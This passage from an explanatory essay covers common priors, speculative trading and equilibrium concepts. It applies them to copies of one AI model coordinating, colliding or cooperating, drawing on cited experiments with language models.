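After good news, believers bid the price up to 0.80. After bad news, sceptics will still pay 0.50. The asset can therefore be sold tomorrow for an average of 0.65, and competition raises today's price to that level. Believers pay 0.65 because they can sell to sceptics after bad news, and sceptics pay it because they can sell to believers after good news. Without resale, neither would pay more than 0.50.

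The extra 0.15 depends on the ban on selling borrowed assets. Without the ban, any trader could borrow the asset, which they value at 0.50, and sell it at 0.65. The extra 0.15 also depends on the news changing which trader is more optimistic. If one trader initially valued the asset at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, and both interpreted the news in the same way, the first would remain more optimistic whatever the news was. She would buy the asset at 0.6, her own valuation, and keep it.

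If all traders were believers, or all were sceptics, the price would be 0.50. Sharing a model can therefore remove this kind of bubble, even if the model is wrong about the news.

### Does rationality require a common prior?

Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Any disagreement must then come from different information, which amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann conceded in 1976 that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But he did not think this was conclusive, because such people might suspect each other of a systematic bias in processing evidence.

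Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have personal tastes but not personal probabilities, even though the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. One common answer is that different priors could explain anything. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, replies that different tastes raise the same problem, yet economists allow them. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also rejects the claim that anything can happen without a common prior.

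Faruk Gul raised a different objection in a 1998 paper, reprinted as *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023). He argued that the prior can be interpreted in two ways. It could describe what players believed before they learned anything, but then nothing in Bayesian reasoning requires them to have agreed, and it's odd for a player to have had beliefs about her own future action. Or it could be only a way of writing down what players believe now about the game and about one another, in which case it is unclear what it would mean for them to share it.

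Aumann replied that the earlier stage could be hypothetical. If people with the same information have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, then they must have a common prior. Hédoin finds this circular, since the first condition is nearly the same as the conclusion. Aumann also doubted that people could have different priors and know it. Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample.

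Hédoin thinks the case for a common prior is especially weak when the uncertainty is about other people. Two people might agree on the odds of a lottery by using the same sensible rule. But if Ann wants to predict what Bob will do, the right probability depends on Bob's own beliefs, so she should use that rule only if she expects Bob to use it too. Hédoin therefore considers whether common priors come from belonging to the same community, when all its members know they belong to it.

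Hanson (2006) makes the narrower case that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. If a trader learns that her prior is 0.6 and not 0.4 because of an accident unrelated to the asset, it's hard to see why she should keep betting on 0.6. This seems the most persuasive argument for common priors, but it applies only to people who agree about what was an accident.

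Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg showed around 2000 that, in a finite model, players' beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when there are no side bets that every player would expect to profit from, whatever that player had learned. An analyst could therefore test for a common prior by looking for such bets instead of asking where the players' beliefs came from.

### What equilibrium predicts without a common prior

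Aumann's 1987 theorem that rational play produces a correlated equilibrium depends on the players having a common prior. When the drivers in the game of Chicken have a common prior, they crash at most one time in five, because their beliefs have to match how often each outcome happens.

Without a common prior, both drivers can be certain that the other will yield. Each then dares, expecting a payoff of 7, but they crash every time and get nothing. Each driver is rational given their beliefs, and can know that the other is rational too. This is a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which players respond optimally to signals but may assign different probabilities to them. The worst such equilibrium has a total payoff of 0, so the efficiency guarantee falls from 60% to zero.

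In 1987 Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel connected this weaker concept to rationalizability. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players' actions, where those actions are themselves best responses to some belief, and so on. If every player's action has to be optimal after every signal, the actions that can be played in a subjective correlated equilibrium are exactly the rationalizable ones. Every action in Chicken is rationalizable, but in the first section's pricing example, holding its price is not rationalizable for a low-cost firm, because cutting is better whatever the rival does.

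### Correlation that beliefs do not reveal

Even with a common prior, an analyst who knows every player's beliefs about the payoffs can miss correlation that changes the outcome. In Chicken, everyone knows the payoffs. Suppose each driver also has one of two types, labelled "yield" and "dare", and chance draws the pair of labels just as the referee drew cards. A driver's two types have the same beliefs about the payoffs, about the other driver's beliefs about the payoffs, and so on. An analyst who recorded only those beliefs would treat the two types as one and miss the equilibrium in which each driver earns 5.

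Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, proved that every model of this kind can be split into a unique model without duplicate types and a unique correlation device with "individually uninformative" signals. This means that a player learns nothing about the underlying game from her own signal alone.

Copies of an AI model could have such a device by accident, for example a timestamp or a meaningless phrase in a shared news feed. Asking each copy for its valuation would not reveal the device.

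### Traders built on a few models

Copies of one AI model come close to having a common prior because they have the same training. If they disagree about an asset, it is mostly because they have seen different documents, as Harsanyi's view requires. But users can also give copies different priors. An instruction to be optimistic contains no evidence about the asset, yet it could move a copy's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6.

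Copies may also fail to realise that they share a prior. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual argument for common priors implies only that rational people use the same prior, not that they know what it is. Suppose the buyer and seller in the five-signal example use the same model, but each thinks the other probably starts from a very different prior. The buyer may then attribute the seller's consent to general pessimism rather than to evidence, and they may trade after all.

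Models from different companies are not guaranteed to share a prior, although their errors are often strongly correlated, as the hiring studies found. The theory therefore suggests that markets with several models should have more speculative trading than markets with one, if the models can identify their trading partners.

The experiments so far offer only indirect evidence. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models in a market that reliably produces bubbles when people trade in it. Some markets contained copies of one model, and others contained a mix of models. The models generally kept prices near the asset's true value, showed only a slight tendency toward bubbles and varied less in their strategies than people do. But the true value was known, so there was less room for different priors than there is with most real assets.

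*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) measured the beliefs of AI traders directly and found that they traded more when their expectations of future prices were further apart. Different priors would have this effect, but different information would too if the agents did not consider what the other side's willingness to trade implied.

Identical traders can also fail to reach an equilibrium for a reason unrelated to beliefs. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) model agents that must each commit to a repeating sequence of actions, with more powerful agents using longer sequences. Suppose two agents play matching pennies, in which one wins if their coins match and the other wins if they don't. If their sequences have the same length, each agent's best reply to the other's sequence wins every round. They can't both win every round, so there is no equilibrium. If one sequence is one step longer, every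 position in one eventually meets every position in the other equally often. Only the share of heads in each sequence then matters, and both agents can safely choose about half. Li and Deng call the endless adjustment between identical agents "trade", but no one in their model exchanges an asset, so their result does not contradict the no-trade theorem.

### When everyone shares the same wrong model

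A common prior can rule out speculation and still be wrong. Ordinarily, experience would correct it, but this can fail if the truth is not among the possibilities that the traders consider. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 to describe such cases. Each player has a set of models of the world, which may not include the true one. In equilibrium, players choose what is best given their beliefs, and they believe only the models that best fit the data that their own choices produce. The measure of fit for a model m is

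K(m) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y)/Qₘ(y)],

where the sum runs over possible observations y, Q(y) is the true probability of y given what everyone is doing, and Qₘ(y) is the probability under the model. A value of zero means that the data and the model agree perfectly. If the true model is always available and the data are rich enough to identify it, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Suppose an asset is worth v to its seller and v + 0.3 to a buyer, where v is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows v. The buyer makes one offer, and the seller accepts if the offer is above v. The buyer knows how often sellers accept each price, but wrongly believes that their willingness to sell is unrelated to v.

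In the Berk–Nash equilibrium the buyer offers 0.2. It gets only assets with v below 0.2, which are worth 0.4 to it on average, and concludes that all assets are worth about that much. If that were true, an offer of p would earn p(0.4 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.2. Everything the buyer observes fits its model, so K is zero. But the average asset is worth 0.8 to it, twice what it believes.

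A buyer that understood the sellers would offer 0.3, because higher offers also attract better assets. Its average profit would rise from 0.04 to 0.045, and trades would happen 30% of the time instead of 20%. The mistaken buyer could discover this by trying higher offers, but it has no reason to under its model. If many buyers use copies of the same model, each in its own market, pooling their records will not help, since all the records come from offers of 0.2.

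The error here is to ignore the information in the other side's consent to trade, as the naive traders did in the five-signal example. Talking to other agents may not fix such errors. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (2022) treats two language models as Bayesians who communicate, and finds that when they have the wrong model of how their beliefs are structured, they perform worse than they could.

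### When traders no longer understand each other

Traders with different priors can still understand each other. The believer and the sceptic each know what the other thinks the news means, and both can predict the price. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August 2026, the economist Markus Brunnermeier considers what would happen if AI agents took away this mutual understanding. He says parties have a common understanding when they can translate their descriptions of the world into one another's terms and everyone knows that they can. They don't have to agree on probabilities.

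Brunnermeier worries about asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents can predict how people will respond but people systematically misread the agents. The standard example is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators thought the move was a mistake until they worked out why it was good.

As a result, prices would become harder to interpret. In the five-signal example, only someone who knows how traders respond to each signal can infer signal 1 from a price of 0.8 or signal 4 from a price of 0.75. If most trades come from models that nobody can interpret, people can't infer the information from the price. Brunnermeier expects some people would then leave the market and others would be slower to buy when prices fall for no reason they can see.

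Brunnermeier is less certain whether AI traders would act together. Similar models could make tacit coordination easier, but human Go players became more varied and creative with help from AI. He suggests that regulators require a variety of trading systems, keep a separate market where people can trade without AI agents, and test what would happen if a widely used model failed. He calls these policy ideas speculative and the scenario extreme, and he expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

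Requiring a variety of trading systems could make disagreement about what news means more likely. As the believers and sceptics illustrate, that disagreement can keep a price above everyone's valuation. Outsiders would also have to understand several kinds of trader to learn anything from the price.

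## Copies of one model that must match or avoid each other

Agents that must avoid each other need some variety. Two copies of one AI model that face the same choice and cannot communicate can match every time. But if they must choose differently between two options, they collide at least half the time, while two suitably different models would never collide. In experiments, copies match far more often than people do, and they also collide far more often than necessary.

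### What one common rule can achieve

Suppose two drones must each pick one of k landing pads at the same moment. Both run the same model and have the same information. If the model picks pad j with probability qⱼ and each copy draws independently, both pick pad j with probability qⱼ². The chance that they agree is therefore

Σ qⱼ² = 1/k + Σ (qⱼ − 1/k)².

The right side is lowest, at 1/k, when the model picks every pad with equal probability, and rises to 1 when it always picks the same pad. A model that picks one of two pads 80% of the time picks the same pad as its copy 68% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no preference.

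If the drones run different models, which pick pad j with probabilities pⱼ and qⱼ, they pick the same pad with probability Σ pⱼqⱼ. This is zero if one model always picks the first pad and the other always picks the second.

Larger groups of copies find it harder to spread out. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that N copies choosing among K options all choose differently with probability at most

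(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Five copies that have to divide five tasks succeed at most 3.8% of the time.

A coin toss that both drones see does not lower the floor of 1/k, because they still follow the same rule after seeing it. To do better, they need something that differs between them, such as the private instructions the referee gave the drivers in Chicken.

Independent players, unlike copies, find it harder to match than to avoid each other. If two players choose among k options and receive 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the worst Nash equilibrium is for both to choose uniformly at random, which gives an average payoff of 1/k. The price of anarchy is therefore k. If they instead receive 1 for differing and 0 for matching, every Nash equilibrium gives an average payoff of at least 1 − 1/k, because a player can always choose the option its partner is least likely to choose.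 With ten options, the price of anarchy is 10 for matching and only about 1.11 for avoiding.

Copies that always pick the same pad get 1 in the first game and 0 in the second. In the second game, that is worse than any Nash equilibrium. Either drone would gain by switching pads alone, but changing the model's choice makes both drones switch.

### Focal points for people and for models

People trying to match each other's choices succeed much more often than chance would predict. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling showed that most people say heads when they and a partner win a prize for naming the same side of a coin. An option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs is called a focal point.

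Ballestero and colleagues compared 301 people with 16 language models on 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, subjects earned a reward only if their answer matched a partner's, and in the divergence treatment only if it differed. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times per treatment, in separate conversations. The table shows how often two answers matched.

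| Treatment | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to, so a large part of their success at matching came from shared habits. They also changed their answers when matching was rewarded. They chose 1 about 6% of the time when any positive number would do, and 79% of the time when they had to match.

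The models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind today's best. Results varied widely between models. When copies were trying to choose differently, copies of DeepSeek-R1 made the same choice 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time, about as often as when they were trying to match.

Matching is less reliable when the partner is a different model. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, a pool of seven models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the focal answer often depended on culture. When asked to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people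 or better.

More reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long rationale and then picked the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so picking the first option would match a partner's choice only if the partner saw the same order.

### Why copies collide when they try to differ

Most of the models that Ballestero and colleagues tested seemed to understand the divergence task, since their written reasoning was mainly about finding an obscure answer. But copies that reason alike tend to find the same obscure answer. When the models had to name a colour that their partner would not name, 26% of their answers were "teal".

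The models could produce other answers. When the researchers asked them to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies chose the same answer 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the divergence treatment. Choosing uniformly at random would have reduced agreement to about 2%.

Users can also raise a model's temperature, which makes its output more random. At the highest temperature, copies agreed less in all three treatments, and at the lowest they agreed more. Raising the temperature therefore helps copies avoid each other but makes them worse at matching. Even at the highest temperature, copies were worse than people at avoiding each other.

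Pairing different models worked better, as the table shows. The researchers also gave copies personas based on the age, gender, job, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. This made copies behave somewhat more like people, but they still collided more often. In pairs of different models, personas did not reduce collisions any further and made matching worse.

Newer models still have trouble randomising. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that when a game called for gradually changing probabilities, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro jumped from one option to the other. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose an option with a given probability, such as one in four. None did this reliably without help, even when they could see their earlier choices. Giving them a random-number tool largely solved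 the problem.

Averages can hide this failure. In one of Foster's games, the equilibrium was to choose each of two actions half the time. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, but it appeared to play the equilibrium because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts. Two copies with the same prompt would have made the same choice every time.

### Giving copies a way to tell themselves apart

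If two copies randomize privately over k options, they can only bring the chance of a collision down to 1/k. If they can also tell each other what they drew, they can avoid collisions almost entirely. Each copy draws a random number and announces it, and the copy with the higher number takes the first option. Both copies still follow the same rule, but they choose differently because their numbers differ.

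In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) built this idea into a system that trains one policy for all agents. In a game that gives a reward only if two agents choose different actions, their system succeeded every time, while deterministic methods succeeded about half the time.

Copies that cannot exchange messages need an existing difference between them. Yuan and colleagues labeled two copies of a Qwen model Leader and Follower and asked them to take eight targets within ten rounds. In one version, an agent could take a target only by acting alone, while in the other, both agents had to choose the target in the same round.

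| Instructions to each copy | Success when they must split up | Success when they must meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% |
| Predict the other copy, then respond | 73% | 87% |
| Work out a division of labour from the scene and your label | 99% | 100% |

Predicting the other copy helped the agents split up but made them worse at meeting. A model mostly repeats its own reasoning when it predicts its copy. When several targets look equally good, the copies may settle on different guesses.

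The labels were useless by themselves, because the label "Leader" does not determine which targets belong to the leader. In the most successful method, each copy first worked out whether the task required meeting or splitting up. Both then derived the same division of targets, and each took the part assigned to its label.

### Does beating Nash show reasoning about a copy?

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-shot games without communication. They told each model that its partners ran the same model, and scored the results by

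s = (a − N)/(O − N) if a ≥ N, and s = (a − N)/(N − W) if a < N.

Here a is the players' joint payoff, N is their joint payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and O and W are the best and worst possible joint payoffs. The score is 0 when a equals N, 1 when a equals O, and −1 when a equals W.

The two strongest models beat Nash in nearly all of the two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Some of the other 11 models, which were much smaller, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt, where joint effort gives the highest payoff but a safe option guarantees a smaller one.

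In games that rewarded copies for choosing different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5. With two equally good actions, a score of −0.5 means that the copies chose differently only 25% of the time. The models only had to state their probabilities, and the researchers calculated the expected payoffs from those. An inability to draw random numbers therefore doesn't explain the low scores, since a model could have scored zero by writing "50–50".

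A model can score high in a matching game without reasoning about its partner. Two copies of a program that always answers "A" would score 1. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels to control for this kind of habit, but copies that always pick the first option will still match if they see the options in the same order. Every model also knew that its partner was a copy, so the experiment cannot show whether knowing this made a difference.

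Ballestero and colleagues tested this by telling models that they faced an identical copy. This raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when the models had to match and lowered it by 2.0 points when they had to differ. These results and the 58% agreement in the picking treatment suggest that copies match mostly because they have the same habits, and partly because they reason about what stands out.

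Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that the partner's identity had a larger effect in a repeated game in which players contribute to a common fund. Telling models that they were playing against themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated. Identity may matter more when players are tempted to exploit each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Shared habits less easily explain how copies of the strongest models avoided each other. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, which would mean that its copies chose differently at least 93% of the time if there were two equally good actions. Two copies that apply the same rule to the same input can differ at most 50% of the time, so Luna's copies must have used some difference between their prompts, most likely that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. This is better evidence that the copies reasoned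 about their partners, although a habit of linking Player 1 with the first option would have the same effect.

Results were worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B beat Nash in most types of game, but most other models fell below it in half of them. With three actions, nearly every score was negative, and the highest was 0.24. An agent with several teammates has to consider many more ways the team might split among the actions. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unclear whether those models would have declined as much.

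### Choosing the best rule for everyone

Game theory usually asks what one player should do, given what the others do. A developer whose model runs every agent faces a different problem, because any change to the model changes all of the agents. The developer should choose the common rule q that maximises

U(q, q, …, q),

where U is the expected payoff when every agent follows q.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, illustrate this with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The taxis earn a joint payoff of 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If each goes to work with probability p, the expected payoff is

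1 + 2p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.5. Tossing a coin is therefore the best common rule, and it achieves 75% of what two taxis with different instructions could.

Sometimes the best common rule does not divide the work. In another example, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If each robot chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one chooses b only 39% of the time. They do better by all choosing a, unless a successful split earns more than about 2.6 times as much.

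In both examples, all the agents receive the same payoff. Emmons and colleagues proved that in such games, if no small change to the common rule would improve the payoff, the rule is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could raise the payoff by changing only its own behaviour, however large the change.

To see why, suppose that one agent could raise the payoff by switching to some action. Now let all n agents shift a small probability δ toward that action. The chance that this changes exactly one agent's choice is about nδ, while the chance that it changes two or more choices is of order δ², which is much smaller. The new payoff is therefore approximately

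U(old rule) + nδ × (gain from one agent's switch).

For small δ this is an improvement, so the old rule was not a local optimum. The theorem still holds approximately if the agents' payoffs differ slightly or if training stops just short of the optimum.

The converse is false. Suppose each group of passengers is large enough to need both taxis, so the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither taxi can do better by changing its rule alone. But the expected payoff is now p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1/2. A developer who checked only whether a single taxi could do better might accept the worst common rule.

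The best common rule may be unstable if several agents change their behavior in different ways. In the first taxi game, if one taxi goes to work with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52. Once one taxi leans toward work, the other does better by going home. Emmons and colleagues proved that, except in certain games with ties, a locally optimal common rule withstands small joint changes of this kind only if it is deterministic. When they generated games with random payoffs, the best common rule they found was randomized in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the number of players and actions.

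This instability can be useful because it points toward a better division of labour. But retraining only one taxi cannot raise the payoff above 1.5, so the developer has to change both.

### When people write the instructions

The copies in these experiments had nearly identical instructions, and copies that work for different people may behave less alike. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that outcomes varied at least as much when people bargained through AI agents as when they bargained directly.

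Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they were bargaining over $4,000. Participants earned more if their agents got better deals, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, while a numerical representation of their instructions explained 63%.

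These results are consistent with the agreement formula, because an agent's probabilities depend on its instructions as well as its model. Two people who write different strategies are in effect using different rules. The personas that Ballestero and colleagues tried added much less variety, perhaps because a few facts about a person give an agent little basis for choosing a city or a colour.

Ballestero and colleagues also note that a buyer and a seller have different roles and conflicting interests, whereas the subjects in their own experiment were in identical positions. A wide spread of car prices does not show that two buyers' agents would avoid bidding on the same car. The participants also had good reason to write detailed instructions. People who send their agents the same one-line request all leave most of the decisions to the model.

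## The prisoner's dilemma when like meets like

Copies that want to match each other's choices can follow their shared habits. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Correlated information cannot change this incentive. Cooperation can survive, however, if cooperators meet each other more often than by chance, or if players can base their choice on how similar their opponent is.

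The name comes from a story about two prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. A simpler version is easier to calculate with. Each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, which is larger than c. Paying counts as cooperating and refusing as defecting. If b is 3 and c is 1, the payoffs are as follows (first player's payoff first):

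| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

### Why a correlation device cannot help

In Chicken, a driver told to yield wanted to obey because the other driver might have been told to dare. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate always saves 1 by disobeying, whatever the other player has been told. If a device recommends cooperation to a player with probability p, the sum in the condition for correlated equilibrium is

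−c × p,

which has to be at least zero, so p must be zero. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium, as Spohn (2007) notes in *Dependency Equilibria*.

Correlated types fail to produce cooperation for the same reason, as long as every type faces these payoffs. Even if you could infer from your type exactly what your opponent will do, defecting would still save you 1. The correlated costs in the first section created a new equilibrium only because a high-cost firm wanted to hold its price if its rival did. Here no player wants to cooperate, even with an opponent who is certain to cooperate. The players get a total of 0 in equilibrium when they could have had 4, so the efficiency guarantee is zero whether their information is independent or correlated.

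### When cooperators meet each other more often

In a large population, each member follows a fixed policy of cooperating or defecting, without deliberating, and plays against one partner. Policies that earn more become more common through inheritance or imitation. In a model Alan Grafen introduced in 1979, a player meets someone with the same policy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

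Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner does so with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are

cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

defector: b(1 − r)x

The difference is rb − c, so cooperation spreads if

rb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn more than defectors only if r is above 1/3. Suppose r is 1/2 and only 10% of the population cooperates. Cooperators meet other cooperators 55% of the time and earn 0.65 on average, while defectors meet cooperators 5% of the time and earn 0.15. If r is 0.2 instead, defectors earn more even when 90% of the population cooperates, by 2.16 to 1.76. Defectors then take over, and the population's average payoff falls from 1.8 to 0.

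W. D. Hamilton derived this inequality in 1964 for animals that help their relatives, with r as a measure of relatedness. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so with these payoffs it is worth helping a sibling but not a cousin. Bergstrom generalised the idea in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* with an index of assortativity, which is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does. In Grafen's model the index equals r, and it is also the correlation between partners' policies.

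If matching is independent, r is zero, so a cooperator always earns 1 less than a defector and cooperation dies out. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, reached the same conclusion for larger groups that form at random.

Since x cancels out, the starting point doesn't matter. Raising r from 0.33 to 0.34 changes the long-run outcome from universal defection to universal cooperation. The starting point can matter if cooperators are more productive together. Suppose r is 0.2 and two cooperators who meet each earn an extra 0.5. Cooperation then spreads only if more than 75% of the population already cooperates, so both universal cooperation and universal defection are stable.

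Wide use of one AI model does not by itself create this kind of correlation. Suppose 90% of agents run a model that cooperates, 10% run one that defects, and they meet at random. Both kinds meet a cooperator 90% of the time, so r is zero and the defecting model earns more. To protect cooperation, agents would have to interact mostly with their own kind, for example if a platform matched its own users with each other first.

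Players can also sort themselves. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), players choose partners using labels that may reveal only part of what others are like. In every stable outcome, partners have the same label.

### Which preferences survive

In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out which preferences evolution favours when players can't observe each other's preferences.

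Let w(x, y) be the payoff from doing x when your partner does y. Suppose a few mutants do x in a population where everyone else does y. A mutant meets another mutant with probability r and an ordinary member of the population otherwise, so it earns on average

(1 − r)w(x, y) + r w(x, x).

If ordinary members already choose the action that maximises this expression, no mutant can do better. They will choose it if the expression describes what they want. Alger's *Evolutionarily stable preferences* gives the name *Homo moralis* to anyone with preferences of the form

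(1 − κ)w(x, y) + κ w(x, x),

where κ, the degree of morality, is the weight that a person gives to what would happen if their partner did the same as they do. Evolution favours a κ equal to r. As *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains, κ = 0 gives the self-interested *Homo economicus*, and κ = 1 gives *Homo kantiensis*, who does what would be best if everyone did it. The usual assumption that people are selfish is therefore what this theory predicts for independent matching.

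In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting changes the utility of *Homo moralis* by κb − c, so the condition is again rb > c. This change does not depend on the partner's action. Someone with κ = 1/2 would cooperate even with a known defector, because 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 from defecting. This differs from reciprocity, where people cooperate only with those who cooperate with them.

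### Should you cooperate with your own copy?

In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter argued that you should cooperate if you know that your opponent has the same information as you and uses exactly the same decision rule. Rational players who face the same problem will reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate and get 2 or both defect and get 0. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

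In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, an open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. You can take the closed box or both. In Lewis's version, your opponent's choice replaces the prediction. You cooperate by leaving the $1,000, and you get the million if your opponent leaves theirs.

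Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what you should expect given that you take it. If your opponent makes the same choice as you with probability p, you should expect pb − c if you cooperate and (1 − p)b if you defect. Cooperating is better if

(2p − 1)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, p has to be above 2/3. In Lewis's version, where the benefit is a thousand times the cost, p only has to be above 0.5005. The quantity 2p − 1 is the probability that your opponent cooperates if you cooperate, minus the probability that they cooperate if you defect. It plays the same role as r did in the population, so the condition (2p − 1)b > c has the same form as rb > c.

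Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because your action does not change your copy's. Whatever your copy does, you get 1 more by defecting. Cooperating would be evidence that your copy cooperates, but they see that as no reason to give up that 1. Defenders of cooperation reply that pairs of cooperating copies get 2 each while pairs of defecting copies get nothing. Causal theorists answer that each cooperator was lucky to face another cooperator and would have got 3 by defecting. Payoff data cannot settle this argument, because both sides agree on what each pair earns but disagree about which comparison should guide a choice.

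The dispute between the two decision theories matters only when a single copy decides for itself. It does not affect the evolutionary result, because policies are fixed before players meet and r only measures how often like meets like. A causal theorist can therefore accept that cooperation spreads when rb > c. A developer who chooses one rule for all copies can ignore the dispute too. The developer's choice causes both actions, so both theories recommend making the copies cooperate if the aim is to maximise their joint payoff.

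### Equilibria in which your action is evidence

Spohn built an equilibrium concept on evidential reasoning. Let p(k | i) be the probability that your opponent plays k given that you play i. A joint distribution of actions is a dependency equilibrium if every action i that you sometimes play satisfies

Σₖ p(k | i) u(i, k) ≥ Σₖ p(k | j) u(j, k)

for every alternative j, where u is your payoff, and the same holds for your opponent. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers disobeying a recommendation keeps the same beliefs about what the other will do. Here those beliefs change with the action.

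For example, suppose mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 1/3, and the two outcomes where only one player cooperates each have probability 1/6. A cooperator's opponent then cooperates two thirds of the time, and a defector's opponent one third of the time. The expected payoff is 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 for cooperating and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for defecting, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

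Mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium. Nobody defects in it, so the probabilities conditional on defection are undefined. Spohn defines them as limits, using distributions that give every action positive probability and approach mutual cooperation. In Chicken, both drivers yielding is another dependency equilibrium and gives each driver a payoff of 6, which no correlation device could achieve.

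But every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection remains possible. Spohn makes a similar point about the argument that people in the same situation will act alike. Two defectors also act alike, so a theory of rational choice still has to explain why people would cooperate.

Spohn left the idea unpublished for many years, and admits that it looks like "causal nonsense", because each player's action seems to influence the other's. He answers that a correlation can have a common cause, such as the shared software of two copies. Spohn and Radzvilas, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, observe that game theorists usually infer evidential independence from causal independence, assuming that players who cannot influence each other's choices also treat their own choices as uninformative about each other's.

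This seems right as a criticism of the usual assumption, and copies of an AI model are a clear counterexample. It doesn't answer the causal theorist, who can agree that your action is evidence about what your copy will do and still see no reason to give up 1. Spohn accepts that players are free to break the link by defecting and only sketches why they might choose not to.

### Programs that read each other

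Causal reasoning is enough to support cooperation if players can commit to a rule that their opponent can see. In a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would cause the other program to defect, and would get at most 0.

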